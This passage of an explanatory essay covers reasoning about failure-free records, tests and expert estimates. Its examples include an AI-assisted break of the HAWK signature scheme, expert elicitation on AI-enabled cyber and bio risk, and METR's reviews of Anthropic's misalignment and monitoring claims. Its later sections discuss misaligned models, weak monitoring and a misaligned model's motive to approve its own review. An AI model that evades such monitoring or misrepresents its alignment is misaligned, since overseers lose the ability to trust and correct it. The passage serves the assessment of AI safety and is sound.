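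The bound is an upper limit and a poor estimate. Drug regulators use it to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, because voluntary reports are too unreliable. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" instead by including everything already known. Suppose one alarm has passed 30 trials and another 3,000, both without a failure. The bounds are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and a museum that treated them as estimates would replace the first alarm only because it had been tested less. If earlier experience with similar alarms is worth about one failure in 1,000 trials,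 the estimates are about 1 in 1,030 and 1 in 4,000, and neither alarm looks in urgent need of replacement.

#### Combining a clean record with an expert's opinion

Trials without failures can't on their own establish a very low failure rate in any reasonable time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take three million uses without a failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that assessors of such systems effectively see only "good news" and argues that they should interpret it conservatively.

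One way to do this also makes use of testimony. In conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to autonomous vehicles, the expert makes one limited statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The analyst then assumes the worst about everything the expert left open. After 300 clean trials, the confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 is at least

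0.8 × 0.999³⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.98

In this worst case, the expert's 80 per cent all sits at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 100. The opinion and the record together support a stronger conclusion than either does alone. However, confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 may still be only 80 per cent, because the true rate could be just above that, where 300 clean trials are almost as likely as at 1 in 1,000. The calculation also depends on the expert's 80 per cent being a sound judgement, which is a lot to assume given how badly many experts do on calibration questions.

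#### What breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that staff would have noticed any failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). If staff notice one failure in five, 300 trials with no noticed failures give a bound of 5 per cent instead of 1. The problem is especially bad for an alarm that fails by staying silent, because staff get no signal that it has failed.

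The same problem affects surveys. *Missing data as data* compares a town where 99 per cent of people say they haven't been burgled with one where only 10 per cent have answered. The first town probably has few burglaries if people are telling the truth. In the second, most of the victims could be among those who didn't answer.

Applying the rule also requires a count of attempts, and years of service are a bad substitute. The head of security's twenty years might include only twelve occasions when someone opened a case with the alarm on and a guard close enough to notice if it stayed silent. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 22 per cent, much higher than "twenty years without a failure" suggests.

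Attackers who adapt cause a deeper problem, because later attempts may be quite unlike earlier ones. A record of 300 failed attempts by opportunists doesn't put any limit on the success rate of a thief who has bought the same display case and practised on it at home.

### HAWK

A new type of attacker ended HAWK's good record in July 2026. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK takes a simple lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a very high-dimensional space, and disguises it. Anyone who could work out how the disguised lattice matches the original could forge signatures.

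The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK for a future standard. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists it among nine schemes that advanced in May after 18 months of evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert.

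Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, calculate that their attack reduces the work of recovering a key from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use. That is still far too many for any computer. They also ran the attack on HAWK-256, a weakened version the designers had provided as a challenge, and recovered secret keys in a few hours on a single server. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by making keys about twice as long, but the scheme's main appeal was its efficiency. NIST records that the designers withdrew the scheme.

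#### What the review had and had not shown

The review had shown that particular attacks failed, and in some cases why. Ludo Pulles, who studied possible attacks on HAWK at the Dutch research institute CWI, wrote in slides for a 2025 talk that it had "dodged two bullets". Pulles explained that one known method breaks a simpler version of the underlying problem, and another works only in number systems with a property that HAWK's system lacks. Reviewers had also found a gap in HAWK's security argument in 2024, when a newly discovered symmetry of the lattice invalidated one of its assumptions. The designers amended the assumption.

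Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, then proved that knowing one further symmetry would roughly halve the scheme's strength in bits. They did not have such a symmetry, and they took the result as evidence that one would be hard to find, because finding it would make HAWK much easier to break. This reasoning assumes that HAWK is hard to break, and they acknowledged that it "may just as well be" that the underlying problem is easier than people thought.

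The review had therefore not shown that nobody could find the symmetry, and Mythos found it. In its second-round report, which Straznickas and Weis quote, NIST said only that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system, and it encouraged further analysis. This did not justify the claim that HAWK was safe because experts had spent two years failing to break it.

Nobody can apply the rule of three to this record, because the rule requires a number of independent attempts and the record gives only a period of two years. In December 2025, Liu was still encouraging people on NIST's behalf to try to break the candidates, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. The attempts were also not independent, since each one left tools and ideas for the next. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI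 helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks "came very close".

A near miss isn't counted as a failure, but it should reduce confidence in a defence when it shows that an attacker needs only one more step. Ducas spoke after the event, when near misses are easy to see. The 2025 slides are better evidence because Pulles wrote them before the event and listed several discoveries that would let an attacker recover a HAWK key, including the missing symmetry.

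#### How much the attacker had changed

The attack did not need radically new ideas. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), describes it as a much more thorough use of well-known tools. Daniël van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week, but its article does not say whether that person had already seen Anthropic's results.

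A serious attempt no longer required as much human effort, though. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a second attack on HAWK, which took a different mathematical route and appeared in a preprint dated eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. The researcher who posted the preprint said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. This attack is weaker than Anthropic's, but it makes it unlikely that Mythos was simply lucky. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. A human specialist with many other projects might well have given up after rejecting the idea.

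When the attacker changes this much, it is sensible to start a new count of attempts and treat the old record as background knowledge. This applies even to schemes that have not been broken. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Claude has since found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematics behind two standards already in use. The standards remain secure against this attack, but they have withstood attackers like Mythos for only a few months, compared with years for human experts.

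The news coverage of HAWK is also an example of dependent reports. Anthropic announced that the expected work needed to break HAWK-256 had fallen from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that this pair of figures is not in the technical paper's results table, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ by one counting method and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² by another. It also points out that other coverage copied the announcement. Ten articles with the figure 2⁶⁴ therefore count as one report. The HAWK team helped to verify the attack, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon said that it checked out independently. These confirmations are much stronger evidence than another ten articles would be.

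### When practitioners and tests disagree

There is a good case for trusting tests first, because testers can count their attempts and control the conditions, other people can repeat the work, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Expert opinion did poorly by comparison in the Baltic exercise, at least if the experts were talking about the same thing the researchers counted.

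In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) submitted a preprint on breaking the HAWK scheme. Less than two weeks later, they revised it to say that they had made a counting mistake and that their main algorithm appeared to be much slower than they had thought. They were competent and reported in good faith, but Anthropic's attack was much easier to trust because, as Green notes, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

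Anthropic had no such check for its other main result, an attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic. That attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the argument for it was correct.

Tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of. HAWK had passed every test for two years because nobody had tried the right symmetry. A good record can also discourage people from testing. When Anthropic's researcher first asked for an attack on AES, the model wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researcher insisted, and the model eventually found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type. The model's pessimism was reasonable, since the full cipher is still safe, but it didn't justify not looking for an attack.

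Both arguments are partly right. A test's results should outweigh testimony about the attacks it included, but they provide little evidence about other attacks. How to handle a disagreement between a test and testimony therefore depends on whether the disputed claim is about attacks the test included.

#### Possibility claims

Suppose the museum's analyst, having heard the guards, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the alarm can fail in the way they describe. The maker's testers found no fault. There was a 30 per cent chance that they would think of opening the case in that way and, if they did, a 90 per cent chance that the fault would show up. Even if the fault exists, they had a 73 per cent chance of missing it, so the analyst should lower the probability of a fault only from 50 to 42 per cent.

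The next step is to have a guard show the testers what happened. Repeating exactly what the guard did raises the test's chance of finding the fault, if there is one, from 27 to 90 per cent. If the testers still find nothing, the probability of a fault falls to 9 per cent. If the guard can't reproduce the failure either, it makes sense to ask what was different on the day, such as a low battery, before dismissing the report.

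When a practitioner says that a defence can't fail and a tester makes it fail, the test result outweighs the testimony if the test was sound. The practitioner's objections can still help to check whether it was, because someone who knows the alarm may notice that the tester used one with a faulty sensor. An objection that would apply equally to any tester, such as the complaint that Blaze knew nothing about locks, doesn't help.

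Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. A failure that testers can reproduce has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by the chance of a false positive, so the ratio is 100 if that chance is 1 in 100. If a system that can fail would do so only very rarely, a clean result has a ratio close to 1, because that system would probably have passed too.

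Kaur also shows that testers who break almost everything are not necessarily the best ones. If a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones, withstanding its attack divides a system's odds of being unsafe by 9. If the team instead breaks 85 per cent of the safe ones, the same result divides the odds by only 1.5. Judging what a pass is worth therefore requires the team's success rate against safe systems as well as unsafe ones.

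#### Frequency claims

For claims about how often a defence fails, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur gives the example of using 520 prompts to test whether an AI model gives harmful answers 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time. No harmful answers would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. But if the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a test with no harmful answers favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3. Tests of this size measure common failures well but are nearly useless for rare ones, so an analyst may have to rely on practitioners and incident records for those.

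Arithmetic can resolve some disagreements about how often a defence fails. Suppose a bank's fraud investigator thinks that 1 in 50 callers who pose as a customer get past the telephone check, but a tester fails in all 40 attempts. If the investigator is right, the chance of that result is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the test is little evidence against the estimate.

If the tester gets through 12 times out of 40, chance can't explain the difference between 30 per cent and 2 per cent. The investigator may be overlooking frauds that customers haven't noticed yet, and the bank can check for those by going back over a sample of old calls. Or the tester may be better at this than most fraudsters, in which case both figures could be right. If 5 per cent of the callers are as good as the tester and the rest succeed 2 per cent of the time, the overall rate is

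0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034

The skilled callers would then be responsible for nearly half of the successful frauds, although the investigator might never have dealt with one.

If the two figures describe the same callers, the bank can treat the investigator's estimate as a small number of extra trials. If the estimate counts as 50 trials with one success, adding it to 12 successes in 40 tests gives 13 in 90, or about 14 per cent. After 400 tests with 120 successes, the combined figure is about 27 per cent, and the investigator's estimate has little effect. Choosing the number 50 is a judgement, best based on the investigator's record on calibration questions.

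## Expert judgement about AI safeguards and AI-assisted attacks

Much of what anyone can say about how well AI safeguards work, or how much AI helps an attacker, still comes from experts' estimates. A bank that has made 400 test calls hardly needs its investigator's opinion, but AI companies and the people who check on them usually lack that kind of evidence. Models change every few months, so a record of past attacks soon goes out of date, and the outcomes that worry people most have never happened.

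### Sorting attackers by what they can do

An early template for this work was *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. No public count of attempts to steal weights existed, so Nevo's team studied attacks on other targets and interviewed security experts. They identified 38 distinct ways someone could obtain the weights.

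Nevo's team also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale as running from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority operations by institutions with strong cyber capabilities (OC5). Nevo's team used experts' judgement to estimate roughly how likely each class was to succeed by each route. They then described five levels of security, each meant to stop the matching class.

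Specifying the attacker makes experts' disagreements easier to interpret. If two experts disagree about whether a thief could bribe an employee, it can't be because one imagined a teenager and the other a foreign intelligence agency. But it is hard to combine 38 separate estimates, one for each route, into an overall one. If the routes were independent, an attacker who tried them all would succeed 32 per cent of the time with a 1 per cent chance by each route, and 86 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent chance. Few experts can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one, and real routes aren't independent, so the list is better for finding the weakest route than for calculating the chance of a theft.

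Later researchers have reused the classes, including for attacks that don't involve stealing weights. RAND reported in 2026 that AI agents now put some attacks within reach of novices. If so, a person who would once have been OC1 may now belong in a higher class.

### From benchmark tasks to a chance of success

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure how good a model is at hacking. A benchmark score doesn't show how much harm a criminal could do with the model. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, ran a small pilot to see whether experts could estimate that harm from benchmark scores, and Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

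In the pilot's scenario, a criminal gang tricks its way into a large American company with targeted emails, installs malicious software, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers divided this into six parts: the number of gangs, how often each tries, the chance of success at each of three steps, and the damage. They asked about only one of the steps, making and installing the malicious software, and told the experts to assume that the earlier steps had worked.

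To describe the AI model's ability, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. Its makers recorded the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which is a fair guide to how hard the puzzle is for a model too. The researchers picked five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the gang was to succeed if that was the hardest puzzle its model could solve. Every expert started from a baseline of a 25 per cent chance without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

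The workshop followed the IDEA protocol but lasted only two hours, online. Participants had fifteen minutes for each puzzle. They spent seven and a half minutes reading about it and making a first estimate, five discussing it, and two and a half revising. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. On average they put the gang's chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

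The first of those results is weak. The experts worked in two groups, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That is more than the rise of 5 to 10 points that the experts attributed to current models. The result for stronger models is a bit more convincing, because both groups' estimates rose with the puzzle's difficulty and several experts said the last two puzzles were much harder than the others. Even so, one would expect experts to think that a better model would help a gang at least as much as a weaker one.

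The shared baseline is another problem. It makes the experts' answers comparable, but people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. If the forecasters' 25 per cent was wrong, the experts' figures are probably wrong in the same direction. The researchers also left out two experts' answers after learning in later discussions that those experts had misread the question. Checking was sensible, but the researchers could easily have missed a misreading that produced an ordinary-looking answer.

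#### What the question left out

The pilot says nothing about whether safeguards work. The researchers told the experts to assume that the gang already had full use of the model, either because it had got round the safeguards or because it had the weights. To include the safeguards, an analyst needs the chance *a* that the gang gets that far:

chance of success = *a* × (chance with the model) + (1 − *a*) × (chance without it)

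If a strong model raises the gang's chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent, safeguards that always fail leave it at 50 per cent. Safeguards that keep out four gangs in five lower it to 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 30 per cent, which removes four fifths of the added risk. People who test safeguards for a living are much better placed to estimate how often they keep gangs out than people who study malicious software. The formula overstates the protection in one respect, because a gang blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model or download one whose weights are public.

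### Nine kinds of attack

In the larger study that SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the damage as well. They built models of nine kinds of attack, each with the same basic form:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each of the nine attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into fourteen broad tactics. They based the figures for attacks without AI on incident data, past cases and a specialist's review. For one attack, ransomware from an OC3 group, nine experts estimated how AI would change each figure, in two rounds with a moderated discussion in between. Language models produced more estimates than the human panel could, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

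A computer drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times for each expert, then pooled all the results. Pooling only at the end avoids the error of averaging optimists and pessimists at each step.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a 25 per cent chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. The quantities also depend on how many criminals decide to take up a new tool, and Colson and Cooke doubt that anyone is expert at predicting that sort of choice. The experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable models.

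Multiplying the factors widens these differences. An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent will estimate that it roughly doubles expected damage. One who thinks AI doubles each factor will estimate that it multiplies expected damage by sixteen. The experts don't sound far apart on any single question, but one total is about eight times the other.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, because the field is young and their method has many limitations. They report that the best AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of their nine models. The same team built all nine models and filled them in using largely the same methods, so these results are weaker evidence than seven independent confirmations would be. They argue for publishing numbers anyway because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. That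 seems right, because two people who both call a risk "significant" may never discover that one means twice the damage and the other sixteen times. The numbers can also show which factor is worth measuring next.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

For its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions about biology to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The main question was the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident.

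The median specialist put this at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if orders for synthetic DNA were also checked and developers kept such models under their own control, with protection against misuse. The specialists therefore expected these two safeguards together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

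Events will rarely show who was right about such small chances. The probability of twenty years without an epidemic of this kind is 94 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent, and 74 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, so that outcome would favour the lower figure by a factor of less than 1.3. The estimate for the safeguards is no easier to check as a whole, but a tester could measure parts of it, such as how many suspicious orders a DNA company notices.

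The study included one forecast that people could check quickly. Most of the specialists expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing for the same study indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Specialists in biology may not be specialists in AI, but an error of more than five years is a bad sign for any safety plan that depends on their estimates of how soon AI will reach such abilities.

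The specialists' true estimate for 2025 may not be 1.5 per cent. Someone who thinks that only a model of the 2030s could pass a test will picture a model with many other abilities too. When an ordinary model of 2025 passes, that person could reasonably decide that the test was easier than it looked, and lower the estimate. The test also consisted of questions, while former weapons scientists and the people who interviewed them stressed skills that researchers learn with their hands. The only way to find out the specialists' estimate is to ask them again, now that they know the result.

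### Language models as panel members

Consulting a panel again is slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and by then there may be a new generation of AI models to ask about. Language models can answer the same questions in minutes, but it is hard to find out whether their answers are any good.

SaferAI's December study compared the two kinds of panel. The language models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often much lower, so their estimate of total risk was lower too. The models' ranges were also narrower than the humans', especially for the most capable AI, where the humans disagreed most.

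Lorenz and Fritz ran a more thorough set of tests, though Fritz had also contributed to the December study and so was not fully independent of it. Their panel was five copies of one language model, each told to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy mediated between rounds. Since nobody can observe the true answers to most questions about risk, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass.

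#### Predicting a hidden score

The first test measured accuracy on a question with a known answer. The researchers took published results showing how often various AI agents succeeded on three security benchmarks. They hid one result, showed the panel the rest, and asked for the missing figure. Panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true figures, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

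In the second test, the researchers removed information to see whether the estimates got worse, and they did. Without the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation was negative on two of the benchmarks, at −0.22 and −0.40. A panel that guesses near the average of the remaining scores will tend to get the order backwards, because hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low score raises it. Most of the improvement came from learning which agents were involved, and descriptions of the benchmark alone made little difference.

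These are good results, but predicting a benchmark score is much easier than predicting a crime. A panel that knows one model is newer and better than another, and can see the scores of twenty similar agents, has most of what it needs to predict a score. No panel has comparable data on the success rates of criminal gangs. On one benchmark, the panels' biggest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the ones they could see, and questions about the risks of future AI nearly always involve systems better than any yet seen. The ranges that panel members called plausible also contained the true figure only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

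#### Agreement with people

The researchers also gave their panels the questions from both SaferAI studies. How closely a panel agreed with experts depended on the model and on which experts it was compared with. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human groups by only 5 points on average. The human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the first group and generally gave higher estimates.

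In the December study's questions, the panels' estimates were again fairly close to people's for probabilities and less close for counts of attackers and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted that AI would increase the counts more than the humans did, at least for the most capable models, whereas SaferAI's language models had mostly predicted smaller increases than people did. A simple correction, such as doubling a language model's estimates, therefore wouldn't work.

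Even close agreement with human experts would not show that a language model's estimates are accurate. A model that reproduced the answers to the Baltic questionnaire exactly would have overestimated the observed success rate for single attempts by as much as the respondents did. Language models also learn from the same papers and threat reports that experts read, so they probably share some of the experts' mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz accept this and treat the human estimates as a reference rather than as the truth.

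An analyst should not count nearly identical answers from five simulated specialists as five independent judgements, because the agreement may come from the model they share. Before any discussion, specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the first figure fell to 0.5 and the second hardly changed. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging how uncertain an estimate is by looking at the differences between models and at the first-round answers.

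#### Finding a badly worded question

Language models may be more useful for testing the questionnaire. On one question about ransoms, both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels gave answers well below the human experts'. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the average among those who pay, but most panel members had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found this by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question, the GPT panel's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median.

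A trial run like this before the Baltic exercise might have exposed the ambiguity in its questionnaire. However, Lorenz and Fritz looked for a misunderstanding because the panels disagreed with people. If researchers investigate only disagreements, they will correct the errors that make the two panels differ but keep the errors they share, and the agreement will look better than it should.

A human expert might tolerate fifteen calibration questions, but a language model can answer thousands without tiring, which is a great advantage when scoring it. AISI's timed hacking tasks would make good questions, provided the results weren't in the model's training data.

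### Assessors inside the companies

Neither kind of panel can consider evidence that a company keeps private. Some AI companies have therefore begun to let outside experts see confidential material and publish a judgement about it. The main group doing this is METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Much of the report concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its precautions would probably prevent most of the harm from any misalignment it had missed. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic rated this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in the previous report.

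According to the same commentary, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk because of it. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, so its staff might well have honestly said no if asked during those months whether the classifier had ever failed.

The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval is very weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have good reason to approve. A specific criticism that people could check would be stronger evidence.

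#### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

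The reasons matter as much as the rating. Imagine that a company and a reviewer both put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but for different reasons (the numbers are invented):

| | Model is misaligned | Model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

The company and the reviewer agree completely about the present model. If the next model is certainly capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 0.2 per cent and the reviewer's to 10 per cent. A newspaper that reported only that the reviewer "agreed the risk was low" would have left out the reviewer's little confidence in the safeguards. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited abilities, a reason that becomes less reassuring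 with every new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk if there was one, which limits the evidence their agreement provides. For example, if they would have rated a low risk as low 95 per cent of the time and a higher risk as low 70 per cent of the time, their verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of low risk.

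METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, because they could help someone evade the monitoring. But the company chooses what to withhold, so the public evidence is not a fair sample.

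#### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change. A veto right does limited damage to a favourable review, because the company would have let it through anyway. But it may keep unfavourable reviews from ever appearing, and nobody will know they are missing unless the company has announced that a review is under way. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften criticism in advance.

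The terms for later work are better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto the team's reports, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

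In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a delay lasts three months, OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time the finding about it is published.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators also depend on the company for access and may not want to lose it. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may also come to like them. Bank examiners have the same problem, though the law backs their requests for documents.

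#### Mostly redacted

METR's next big assessment showed how much readers may have to take on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix weak safeguards. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public.

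Redaction on this scale was new. In the spring, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises what METR could say. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's table of the important evidence shows which parts readers can't see. This helps, but METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but no other outside expert can read it.

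The assessment also shows why an assessor needs more than the staff's opinions. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR wanted to know about the company's progress, so it treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

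In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was little evidence either way, because it was too small, its wording and answer options were poor, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research since its release. The second reason, like any record without failures, depends on somebody noticing and reporting a failure if one happens.

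By the autumn the judgement was less clear-cut. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold works only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, and here experts with exceptional access to the evidence couldn't be sure.

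Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks outside assessment isn't enough on its own. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even an auditor working inside a company therefore has nothing definite to audit, and standards can't develop if every conclusion rests on judgement that outsiders can't examine.

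A company could make some claims precise without revealing much. For example, it might state that its monitoring catches at least 95% of planted violations of a certain type. An assessor could plant such violations and publish how many the monitoring caught, without explaining how it works.
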